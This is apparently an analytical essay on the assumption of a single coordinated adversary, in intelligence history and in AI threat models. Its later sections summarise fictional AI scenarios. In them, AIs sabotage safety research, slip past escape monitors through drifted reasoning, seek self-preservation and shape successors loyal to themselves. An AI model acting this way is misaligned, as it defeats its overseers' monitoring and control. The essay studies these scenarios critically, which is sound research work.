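# The assumption of a single, perfectly coordinated adversary in AI threat models

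## What is assumed when an adversary is treated as one coordinated mind?

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, with what aims and abilities, and by which steps. Security engineers write threat models for banks and power grids, intelligence services write them for hostile states, and AI developers write them both for people who might misuse an AI model and for the model itself. Many threat models contain a unitary adversary, an opponent that the analyst treats as one decision-maker with one set of goals, even when it is really a ministry, a gang or several hundred AI programs. The analyst often also assumes that this decision-maker carries out its plan without error.

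An invented attack makes the two assumptions easier to see. A gang wants to extort a chain of hospitals. Its plan has six steps: trick an employee into giving up a password, get into the network, copy the patient records, delete the backups, encrypt everything late on a Friday, and send a ransom demand. In the first version, one person runs the whole attack. The password works on the first day. That person spends three weeks copying records slowly enough to avoid setting off the network's alarms, deletes the backups on Friday afternoon, and starts the encryption at eleven at night, when only two technicians are on duty. By Saturday morning, the hospitals must pay or lose their records.

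In the second version, the gang has the same skills and tools. Two members want the ransom, but two others would rather sell the records quietly and keep their access for a year, and have said so at length in the group's chat. The member who holds the password goes on holiday without passing it on. When the copying finally starts, it goes too fast because the member doing it is selling samples on the side. Somebody encrypts a test server on Wednesday, before a message arrives that reads "not before Friday". A hospital technician notices the locked server, asks around and takes the backups offline. The gang argues about whose fault that was, and one faction sends the ransom demand anyway.

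A list of the gang's skills, money and tools would be the same in both tellings, and descriptions of attackers in published AI safety policies rarely go beyond such a list. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description in twelve AI developers' policies of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company Magic gives an unusually specific description of a talented but malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others use only labels like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain. Zhang proposes six attributes that developers should state instead. These include organisational capacity, but agreement about goals is not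 a separate attribute. Readers who are given only a skill level and a budget have to fill in the rest themselves, and it is easiest to imagine one competent person.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. A misaligned model is therefore one that pursues outcomes its developers did not intend. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, often with little human oversight. For example, it runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Many agents can be copies of one model, but this doesn't necessarily make them one opponent, because identical copies don't automatically share a plan. Each works from its own instructions and its own record of events, and learns what the others are doing only through some channel that connects them.

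### Four properties inside the word "coherent"

The word "coherent", which most people would apply to the first gang but not the second, covers at least four separate properties. An opponent can have some of them without the others.

Goal unity is how far the parts of an opponent want the same outcome. A government can be able to act and still lack it. In 1918 Japan had the troops to intervene in Siberia, but its leaders disagreed about whether to do so without American agreement. The Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to intervene whether or not the United States agreed. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a 1968 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis on how statesmen misread one another, attributes this mistake partly to the Allied ambassadors having talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured going ahead.

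Coordination is how well the parts of a group share information, divide work and time their actions. The American forces before Pearl Harbor had a common goal but still coordinated badly. On 27 November 1941, as Jervis recounts, Washington told General Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had received the intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a possible surprise attack.

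An outside observer can mistake a disagreement over goals for a lapse in coordination, or the reverse. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Officials in each capital tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were expressing official policy, so each government grew more suspicious of the other. Neither government could see whether the other's agents had misunderstood their orders or disliked them. The difference affects what happens next, because clearer orders fix a misunderstanding but not a disagreement.

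Consistency over time is how far an opponent keeps to the same goal and plan. A single air force carried out the German bombing of London, but its purposes changed during the war and it did not always achieve them. The result was an almost random pattern of hits, according to the CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999).

For AI models this property does much of the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February by the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three reasons why a model might do serious damage inside an organisation that relies on it. The model might pursue dangerous goals strategically and persistently; it might pursue them occasionally, in some situations; or it might make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Only the persistent case resembles the planner in the first story. When the company writes of "dangerous coherent misaligned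 goals" it means goals that could move the model consistently, across a wide range of ordinary interactions, so "coherent" here is mainly a claim about consistency over time. (A newer edition followed in August 2026. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, misalignment in high-stakes settings is one of its three threat models.)

Execution, the last of the four, is how reliably an opponent carries out the steps of its plan. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, both Britain and Germany wanted to limit what they bombed. Jervis notes that the attempt broke down partly because neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought it could. Bombs missed their targets even though the crews were loyal and the policy was steady. Anthropic also separated execution from goals in an earlier assessment of its model Claude Opus 4. It was moderately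 confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and it made a separate claim, which could be true or false regardless of the first, that the model lacked the ability to execute complex sabotage reliably.

A little arithmetic shows how much the assumption of flawless execution adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that analysts break a scenario into measurable steps, from the hazard to the final harm, and put a number on each. The hospital plan has six steps. Suppose each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole plan then succeeds with probability $p^6$:

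- With $p = 1$, the flawless planner, it always works.
- With $p = 0.9$ it works about 53% of the time.
- With $p = 0.7$ it works about 12% of the time.

However, the other properties can make up for weak execution. If the gang can try each step twice, and a failed try doesn't alert anyone, a 0.9 chance of success per step becomes 0.99, and the plan works about 94% of the time. A 0.7 chance becomes 0.91, and the plan works about 57% of the time. An opponent who makes mistakes but keeps to the plan may therefore be nearly as dangerous as one who makes none, and an analyst who looks only at the mistakes will miss this.

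Even an opponent who is one person may not fit the assumption of a single, perfectly coordinated mind. A lone attacker has goal unity and coordination more or less automatically, but can still change plans every week and mistype commands. Conversely, strangers who share a cause can all want the same outcome without ever having exchanged a message.

### Mirror-imaging and projected order

Two habits of thought push analysts towards the first telling of the hospital story. The centralised-direction bias is the tendency to see others' actions as more planned and centrally directed than they are. Jervis described it among statesmen, and Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, described it among intelligence analysts. Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an opponent reasons as the analyst would in its place. The textbook example is the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain,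 who on one historian's reading wanted peace and concluded that Hitler must want it too. (Jervis quotes that reading, along with another historian's objection to the broader theory behind it, that British politicians' class background explains how they judged Hitler.)

Mirror-imaging and the centralised-direction bias are easy to confuse, but each on its own would lead to a different mistake. Mirror-imaging projects the analyst's own reasoning onto the opponent, so an analyst who only mirror-imaged would picture an enemy government much like the analyst's own, with feuding departments and lost memos. The centralised-direction bias makes the enemy seem more orderly than anything the analyst has ever worked in. Jervis writes that observers construct a rational explanation for another state's policies "even though they know that such an analysis could not explain their own ...".

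An analyst who asks, "What would I do if I were running this gang?" combines two assumptions. The first is that four quarrelling people act as one planner, and the second is that this planner has the analyst's own judgement. The analyst models the gang on a single sensible person and leaves out the organisation that person works in.

Treating an adversary as one sensible planner can lead an analyst to overrate its discipline and underrate the danger it poses. A hospital's security analyst who imagines such a planner will expect an attack on the backups first and won't think to watch the test server, because encrypting a test server would be foolish. The same analyst might also decide that no sensible criminal would attack a hospital, given the police attention it would bring, but a reckless faction might attack anyway.

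### A mistaken belief, a simplification and a deliberate choice

Suppose three threat models all contain the sentence "The attacker will find and use every gap in the monitoring." On paper nothing separates them.

The first reflects a belief that real attackers are united and thorough. Someone who holds this belief would be surprised to read the gang's chat. If the belief is wrong in the same way about one opponent after another, it is a bias.

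The second writer knows that gangs have factions but leaves them out to keep the analysis manageable. If each of four members could have either of two goals, there are already sixteen patterns of loyalty to consider before looking at anyone's actions. Foreign policy scholars have faced the same trade-off for decades. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a government is a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors, and proposed two alternatives to the model that treats it as a single rational decision-maker. But Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Someone who still models a government as a single decision-maker may understand how governments work but lack a better model.

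Simplifying assumptions do the least harm when they are stated, because readers can then see which possibilities have been set aside and add them back. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) states its assumptions. It separates threat models that argue for their claims about the future from conditional ones, which assume such claims and ask what would follow. Bales's own model is conditional, and its simplification is the opposite of assuming a single adversary. It assumes, without argument, that no single actor will come to dominate the world and that AI agents with insatiable goals won't appear. The catastrophe it explores comes instead from disinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated wealth and other harms that make one another worse.

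Treating an adversary as one coordinated mind can be a worst-case assumption, a choice to design against the strongest possible opponent without claiming that such an opponent is likely. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives the example of a cryptographer who designs a cipher as though an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographer can agree that this is unrealistically pessimistic, since probably nobody is listening most of the time, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against a lazy one. Shlegeris credits a colleague, Mary Phuong, with separating the forecasting question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases in which they do.

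Jervis made a related point about statesmen who, when unsure of a neighbour's intentions, treat it as hostile because they think that is the safe course. They may be overestimating its hostility, but correcting the estimate might not help them. The choice depends on the probability of each error multiplied by the harm it would do, and a needless arms race may seem less harmful than misplaced trust.

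These categories overlap. In a comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a reader observes that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases, so assuming it is also a simplification. Some worst-case reasoning also rests on a factual claim. One reason Shlegeris gives for it is that an intelligent opponent may be searching for whatever the defenders have missed, which is a claim about the opponent that evidence could count against.

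You can tell the three authors apart by how they respond when told that real attackers quarrel and make mistakes. The first will dispute it. The second will agree, and should then be able to show that the conclusion still holds when the quarrels and mistakes are included. If it doesn't, the simplification was a bad one, which is a different fault from bias. The third will also agree, but will answer that the defence has to hold regardless.

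### What would count as evidence of a bias

An analyst who mistakes a divided enemy for a united one has made an error, but not necessarily a biased one, since analysts err in every direction. In his general chapter on biases, Heuer (CIA, 1999) defines a cognitive bias as a mental error that is "consistent and predictable". It affects most judgements by most members of a group to some degree, so evidence for it supports conclusions about the group but not about how any one analyst thinks.

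The most direct test of whether analysts are biased in judging an opponent's unity would compare what they said they believed beforehand with later evidence good enough to settle the matter, such as opened archives, seized chat logs or, for AI agents, logs of their commands and messages. Stated beliefs are needed because a defence plan built for a united enemy may only reflect caution. The test would also have to include cases in which analysts expected a divided opponent and met a united one. If that mistake turned out to be as common as the reverse, analysts would be bad at judging unity but not biased.

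A 1963 study that Jervis cites found that Democratic and Republican members of the US House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united than their own. They can't both have been right, so the error is evident even without archival records. The finding leaves open which side was wrong and in which direction. Members may have overrated their opponents' unity, or they may have underrated their own party's because they knew so much about its squabbles.

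Researchers can also compare what people perceive with what chance would produce. Londoners saw purposes behind the pattern of German bombing and used their theories to decide where to live and when to take shelter. They focused on the few clusters of hits that fitted their theories, but according to the CIA chapter, a postwar examination found the clustering close to random. This is good evidence that people see design where there is little, but weaker evidence that they overestimate unity, because a scattered pattern of bombs could come from a divided air force or from a united one with poor aim.

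Most of the evidence an analyst gets at the time is ambiguous in this way. Two break-ins at two hospitals in the same hour could be the result of a central plan, or of two gangs reading the same report of a software flaw that morning. The break-ins alone don't show which happened, so they aren't proof of a plan.

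## Do intelligence analysts overrate the unity of their opponents?

Analysts are said to interpret ambiguous evidence of this kind as signs of a plan. The best-known version of this claim, called the centralised-direction bias, is the ninth of fourteen hypotheses in Jervis's 1968 article. According to the hypothesis, observers fit too many events into one pattern, think the other side agrees with itself more than it does, and overestimate how far it is following a coherent policy. An observer could easily make one of these mistakes without the others.

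Jervis explains the tendency mainly by what observers can see. A foreign ministry sees the final treaty offer or troop movement, but not the meeting in which two departments haggled over the offer or the official who misread an instruction. Because observers see only the result, they look for the reasoning that would have produced it.

This can happen without any hostility. In the early 1960s the United States was promoting the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. Jervis suggests that America's allies may have misjudged how committed Washington was to it, because they dealt mostly with the American officials who strongly favoured it. Similarly, each side in a labour dispute may wrongly believe that the other takes orders from a national union office or a company headquarters.

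Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation if, as Jervis argued in the 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, people also misjudge their own side. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes Jervis as saying that leaders know their own government bargains over policy, but still overestimate how centrally it carries that policy out. Unless they hear otherwise, they assume that their agents are following instructions, as both capitals did in the Samoa dispute. Even a minister has only a partial view of the government, being close to the argument over a decision but far from the people who have to act on it.

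### How a pile of reports becomes a plan

The book in which Heuer discussed the idea began as articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Chapter 11 first describes how analysts explain events in general, then turns to centralised direction.

A scientist can test whether one thing causes another by collecting many comparable cases. An analyst explaining why a government moved its tanks on a particular night has only one case, and dozens of other things changed that week. The analyst therefore works like a historian. In the CIA chapter's words, the analyst is "essentially a storyteller", who builds a plot from earlier events, and that plot then limits which endings seem possible.

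Several stories usually fit the same reports, and analysts choose between them largely by coherence, meaning how well the parts fit together. But coherence depends on what the analyst already believes goes with what, which gives some explanations an unfair advantage. For example, "They moved the tanks to frighten their neighbour before the talks" makes a better story than "The army had scheduled an exercise, a colonel misread the map, and nobody told the diplomats", which sounds like a list of excuses even if it is true.

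Chance is the explanation people are least willing to accept. The Londoners who saw German intentions in a nearly random pattern of bombs had no special training, but the chapter also cites a study of research psychologists, who also tended to overlook chance. When their experiments gave unexpected results, they rarely attributed them to variation in the sample, because they could always think of a more persuasive cause.

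The timing of evidence adds to the problem. Heuer grants that analysts know governments blunder, bargain and follow standard procedures in the wrong circumstances, but they seldom have documents to prove it when they need them. They can see a speech or a troop movement this week, while the memoir in which a minister admits that nobody was in charge may come out twenty years later. An analyst who sticks to the available evidence can therefore still overstate how much was planned. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the analyst's thinking, and it is probably the most convincing part.

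Heuer lists four things that analysts do when they assume that a logical, centrally directed plan lies behind a government's actions:

- They expect the government to do things it may never do, if its behaviour really comes from shifting priorities, bargaining or confusion.
- They draw large conclusions from an isolated remark or action by an official who may have been acting alone.
- They overestimate how much the United States can influence that government.
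- They take inconsistent policies for deceit, when the cause may be weak leadership, indecision or bargaining.

The last habit makes the belief in a plan very hard to shake, because an analyst who reads a contradiction between two ministries as a trick will count it as evidence of the government's cunning, when it ought to count as evidence that the government is divided.

### Allison's three models

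Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He analyzed the same events using three models of how governments act, and in doing so developed the standard alternative to treating a state as a single actor.

Analysts who use the rational actor model treat a government like a person who has goals and picks the option that serves them best. They might explain the Soviet Union's decision to put missiles in Cuba by pointing out that it had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and that shorter-range ones in Cuba would narrow the gap. Their work is finished once they find a goal that makes the action sensible.

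In the organisational process model, an action is the output of large organisations following their usual routines. This model can explain a detail that is hard to explain with the first one. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews on the island then built the sites without camouflage, in a layout that American photo analysts recognised from the Soviet Union. A careful planner would not have gone to such trouble to hide the shipments and then left the sites in plain view, but an organisation that builds missile sites the way it always has might well do so.

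In the bargaining model, an action is the outcome of a contest among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power, and it may be one that none of them wanted. Several of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, and the naval blockade he announced came out of most of a week of argument. The bargaining model drops the assumption of goal unity, whereas the organisational model drops that of good coordination and execution.

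The organisational and bargaining models both need information that outsiders rarely have at the time, which brings back Heuer's problem with late evidence. They can also lead analysts who look for factions to overlook the person in charge. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that the emphasis on bureaucratic bargaining obscures the power of the president, who chooses many of the bargainers and decides whose advice counts, and that it gives leaders an excuse for their failures.

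The second edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book by Allison and Zelikow that grew out of this work, opens with an observation from Alexis de Tocqueville about how people explain events. Writers who stand outside politics look for general causes, while politicians, who live among disconnected daily facts, attribute everything to particular incidents. Tocqueville presumed that both were equally deceived, which is a useful warning against taking an insider's stories of chaos as the whole truth.

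### Iraq before 2003

Historians are unusually well placed to check analysts' beliefs about Iraq, because the American-led invasion of 2003 gave them access to millions of pages of the regime's internal records. The governments that went to war believed that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but it had none.

The belief in a central plan to deceive was correct at first. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and sent inspectors to make sure it did. According to *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based on Iraqi records and the private archives of scientists and inspectors, Iraqi weapons scientists recommended telling the inspectors everything, but Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, decided to admit only what he thought the outside world already knew. The inspectors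 soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment for making nuclear weapons.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting the inspectors mainly to keep its options open, and only secondarily to hide past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible conclusion at the time, but nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Saddam had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret, without keeping records that could prove it, and that the programmes were gone by the end of the 1990s.

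Yet Iraqis went on obstructing the inspectors, and analysts in Washington concluded that the regime still had something to hide. In fact, the obstruction continued partly because orders to cooperate didn't get through. When the leadership decided to give the inspectors what they wanted, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order was genuine. Some employees hid valuable documents in their gardens, either to sell them or to keep them until the regime fell. Braut-Hegghammer, a specialist on Iraq's weapons programmes, was surprised by how severe these problems were. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), the article behind the lecture, describes them as "pervasive principal-agent problems", in which the person giving an order can't make sure that others carry it out.

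Obstruction could also come from the top for reasons that had nothing to do with weapons. Saddam had assigned the original cover-up to the Special Security Organization, the secret agency that also protected him from coups. Inspectors needed access to that agency to learn the full story of the deception. But American intelligence had penetrated the inspections, and the United States had already attempted a coup. Helfont, following work by Gregory Koblentz, argues that Saddam refused them access because he feared being overthrown. In this case the regime was acting as one, but analysts misjudged its motive.

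Saddam had also weakened coordination on purpose. Woods told a congressional committee (*Statement of Mr. Kevin M. Woods*, 2006) that Saddam had split Iraq's armed forces into so many separate bodies that none could organise a coup, and had restricted even social contact between senior officers. The regime punished people who brought bad news, so commanders in 2003 reported successes while they were losing. Coordination was very poor largely because power was so centralised.

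In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented this as proof of a cover-up. Dupuis's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a Pentagon study of captured documents concluded instead that the Iraqis were clearing away traces of weapons they had once had. Helfont describes similar orders to clean up a site before an inspection, given for fear that residue from a dead programme would set off a false alarm. A regime hiding weapons and a regime without weapons would both have given such an order. Jervis's last hypothesis concerns this mistake of forgetting that evidence for one's own theory may fit a rival theory equally well.

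When Iraq disclosed more about its past biological weapons in 1995, inspectors and American leaders only became more certain that there was more to find, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Officials responded with more pressure, hoping to force further disclosures.

Even after the war, investigators may have credited Saddam with a more deliberate strategy than he had. The Pentagon study concluded that he had pursued "purposeful ambiguity" for years, leaving doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, Israel and plotters at home. Helfont disputes this. Scholars have found no such strategy in the captured records, and the Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from it. At a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Braut-Hegghammer found that some senior officials didn't believe him. If Helfont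 is right, the investigators mistook mixed signals for a plan, which is the error Heuer warned against.

Overrating the regime's unity only partly explains the failure. Even a perfectly obedient Iraqi state would have faced what Braut-Hegghammer calls the cheater's dilemma. Each new admission proved an earlier lie and strengthened the case for war, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place. Analysts also had good reason to distrust a government that had been caught lying. Their belief that the regime was disciplined had a narrower effect, which was to make every missing document look like the result of an order.

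### Plans that analysts missed

The opposite error would be to mistake a real plan for a series of unrelated events. In most of the famous surprises that at first seem to be examples of this error, the analysts had made a different one.

In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of that route was the same as the route to Norway, so the ships' progress seemed to confirm this expectation until the ships turned out to be part of an invasion. The observers had assumed that Germany was following a coordinated plan, but they were wrong about which plan it was. Jervis notes that German observers made the same mistake in November 1942, when they thought an Allied convoy in the Mediterranean was going to resupply Malta, though it was heading for the landings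 in North Africa.

Egypt and Syria had different aims when they jointly attacked Israel in October 1973. President Sadat of Egypt wanted a limited advance that would restart diplomacy, while Syria wanted the Golan Heights back. They still attacked within minutes of each other. Israeli military intelligence saw the build-up but judged war unlikely, because it assumed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. The Israelis pictured a sensible planner in Cairo who would wait for a war he could win militarily, but Sadat didn't need a military victory to restart diplomacy.

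Heuer describes a case where analysts underrated an opponent's consistency over time. India's government came to power in 1998 partly on a promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Most American intelligence analysts apparently dismissed this as campaign rhetoric and thought the threat of sanctions would deter India. The government then tested nuclear weapons, much as it had said it would. Heuer attributes the mistake to an exaggerated idea of American influence, but the case also shows that governments sometimes carry out their campaign promises.

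The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers seized four aircraft, come closest to a plain failure to see coordination. Before the attacks, different offices handled three leads as separate problems. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about a possible coordinated effort by Osama bin Laden to send students to American flight schools. In August, FBI agents in Minnesota who hadn't seen the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member whose behaviour at a flight school had aroused suspicion. That same month, officials realised that two al-Qaeda operatives whom the CIA had tracked to a meeting in Malaysia the year before were probably in the United States.

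In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission also gave a reason not to judge those offices too harshly. The students named in the Phoenix memo were not the hijackers, and the commission didn't believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take the Moussaoui case more seriously. The agent was right that a plan existed, but inferred it from people who weren't carrying it out. If there had been no attack, the same memo could have been cited as an example of mistaking coincidence for central direction.

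### Nobody has counted

None of this shows how often analysts overrate unity and how often they underrate it. Jervis came closest to a comparison in his eighth hypothesis, where he wrote that there "seem to be more cases" of statesmen wrongly suspecting a major hostile act than of statesmen being lulled by an aggressor. That is an impression from reading history, and it concerns hostility, which doesn't require unity. No published count of the two errors about unity seems to exist.

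Case histories can't easily show whether analysts overrate their opponents' unity, because missing an attack and imagining a united enemy leave different evidence. A missed attack is obvious, and governments appoint commissions to find out why it was missed. When analysts wrongly see a united enemy, usually nothing happens, the enemy's archives stay closed, and nobody learns that the plan was imaginary. Iraq is an exception only because one side captured the other's files. Scholars also study conflicts more than peaceful relations, as *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) points out, so they know little about how accurately governments see each other when things go well.

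Heuer's book is mostly not an independent source for this claim about the bias. The sentence that introduces the claim, that most people are "slow to perceive accidents", matches one that Domsalla quotes from page 320 of Jervis's 1976 book. Heuer adds the account of storytelling and late evidence, and experiments chosen from the psychological literature because they seemed relevant to intelligence work. Heuer concedes in the preface that psychologists may find the result oversimplified.

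Most of those experiments also tested individuals on small, artificial problems. An intelligence estimate passes through editors, rival agencies and people with careers at stake, who may correct a bias or make it worse. Jervis warned in 1968 that states are not individuals, and that the findings of psychology apply to organisations "only with great care".

Research on governments suggests that leaders and intelligence agencies judge adversaries differently. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from meeting their counterparts, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's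 military inventory. Yarhi-Milo studied judgements of intentions and didn't measure perceived unity, but neither meeting a leader nor counting missiles reveals much about who inside a government disagrees with whom.

Even if the bias is real, warning analysts about it may not help much. Heuer compared cognitive biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know how they work. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that methods designed to correct one error can push analysts into the opposite one. Analysts who have learned to distrust the appearance of a neat plan also need to know how much to distrust it, which would require measuring the size of the error.

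Being right also does not prove that an analyst reasoned well. Jervis points out that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each piece of ambiguous evidence into an existing theory just as Chamberlain did. When a decision is made, the view that later proves wrong may have as much supporting evidence as the correct one, or more. Comparing analysts' stated beliefs with later evidence would therefore distinguish bias from bad luck only if the comparison covered many cases, chosen without regard to their outcomes.

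## Do AI risk scenarios assume a unified adversary?

Most of the opponents in AI risk scenarios don't exist yet, so the scenarios can't be checked against an opponent's files, as analysts' judgments of a foreign government sometimes can be years later. Readers can still check which of the four properties (goal unity, coordination, consistency over time and execution) a writer attributes to the opponent, and whether the writer offers a reason for each or just assumes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that policymakers start with a similar question, asking whether a proposal treats humans, AI systems or combinations of the two as the relevant actor.

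### One AI with one goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the single dominant AI scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that an AI that could improve its own design might pull so far ahead of its rivals that none could stop it. He calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", and he calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a "singleton".

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a unified AI that carries out its plans well, though critics can dispute each of them. Human organisations lose much of their effort because their members want different things, whereas identical programs could share one goal. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to protect that goal, because an AI whose goal had changed would stop working towards the old one. Bostrom expects the AI to carry out its plans well because a system that plans far better than its opponents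 should foresee more of what could go wrong. The book also has a chapter on worlds with many competing AIs.

According to Millidge (2026), theoretical work has historically focused mostly on outcomes with one dominant AI, but many competing AIs are more likely. Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow hardware growth, and the leading developers are closely matched. Rivals would therefore probably catch up before a self-improving AI got too far ahead, and they could form coalitions against a leader.

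The best-known recent story about a single AI is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, and everyone ends up dead. Sable can act as one mind because Yudkowsky and Soares give it a "parallel scaling law", an invented technique that makes it perform better the more machines it runs on. It thinks on 200,000 processors at once, which the book compares to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video retelling, quotes these passages.

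The story therefore assumes that Sable's goals are unified and its actions coordinated, but the book does offer a mechanism for its consistency over time. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on the answers it gives, so it repeats the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. It executes its plans well, and even avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still unsolved when the book came out, because a proof would attract attention. But some of its success is luck. Galvanic's alarm for escape attempts fails because Sable's thinking has drifted into something like a new language.

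Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that every version of Sable will be loyal. Sable's instances break into Galvanic's systems to make sure that a smaller model, Sable-mini, turns out exactly as Sable wants. Later, Sable builds a specialist in biomedicine and damages its mind so that it follows orders. Sable seems to worry that its subordinates will be disloyal, as Saddam Hussein worried about his officers.

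AI in Context dropped the parallel scaling law from the video. Its Sable runs as many separate copies, as current language models do, and the makers conclude that a dangerous scenario may not need a major breakthrough in design. But without the scaling law, the copies need a reason to work together and a channel for coordinating.

### A corporation made of copies

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, tries to explain why copies of an AI would work together. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, and these copies do most of its research. When OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 thinks that", they mean the whole collective. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, points out that when people talk about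 an AI, they may mean a single conversation or every conversation that runs on the same trained model. The narration in *AI 2027*, like the staff, mostly uses "Agent-4" in the second sense.

In AI 2027, copies of a model learn to coordinate through training. OpenBrain gives Agent-3 research problems that it must solve with a thousand other copies, and scores it on how impressive the joint result is. Its successor, Agent-4, trains in even larger virtual corporations. Organisations made of copies of the earlier Agent-2 were "not very effective", so AI 2027 doesn't assume that identical copies automatically cooperate well.

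Kokotajlo and colleagues base their account of goal unity on a comparison with human organisations. In their story, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary work. But the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, because this helps it achieve its other goals and because organisations that fail to do so lose out to others. They add in parentheses that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective do the same. These subdivisions would have reasons to compete with one another, like the officials in Allison's bargaining model, but they don't explore this in the story.

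Agent-4 also has a "complicated mess" of drives to do research, learn, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and these shift during training. It doesn't hide them perfectly. Agent-3, which helps to monitor it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity keep raising alarms about deception and takeover. The company's safety researchers work out roughly what is happening, and a committee then has to decide whether to keep using the model.

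In the first of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 has to build a successor, Agent-5, that will serve its interests, but it can't tell which of its many preferences are its real goals. It therefore designs Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. *AI 2027* describes 400,000 copies of Agent-5, linked by a shared memory bank, working as a "near-perfect hive mind".

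In AI 2027, the adversary starts out disorderly and becomes unified by the end. An accompanying technical note suggests that Agent-4 might achieve this by first working out how tiny neural networks function, then extending the methods to larger ones until it could take apart and rewrite a model like itself. The adversary's perfect coordination therefore depends on the success of a difficult engineering project. AI 2027 requires less of Agent-5, noting that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, mainly because the officials it advises already want to believe that it is safe.

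*Threat Model Literature Review*, by safety researchers at DeepMind, summarises an earlier argument by Ajeya Cotra that also involves many copies of a single model. The model, "Alex", learns to please its evaluators while understanding how they think. A company deploys many copies of Alex to automate research, and Alex turns against humans once their control weakens. The reviewers suspect that the argument would work just as well if the copies were rolled out gradually rather than in huge numbers at once. They may be right about the danger from each copy, but the timing would affect coordination, because copies released over two years would have different chances to communicate and different humans watching them.

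### Rival AIs that make deals

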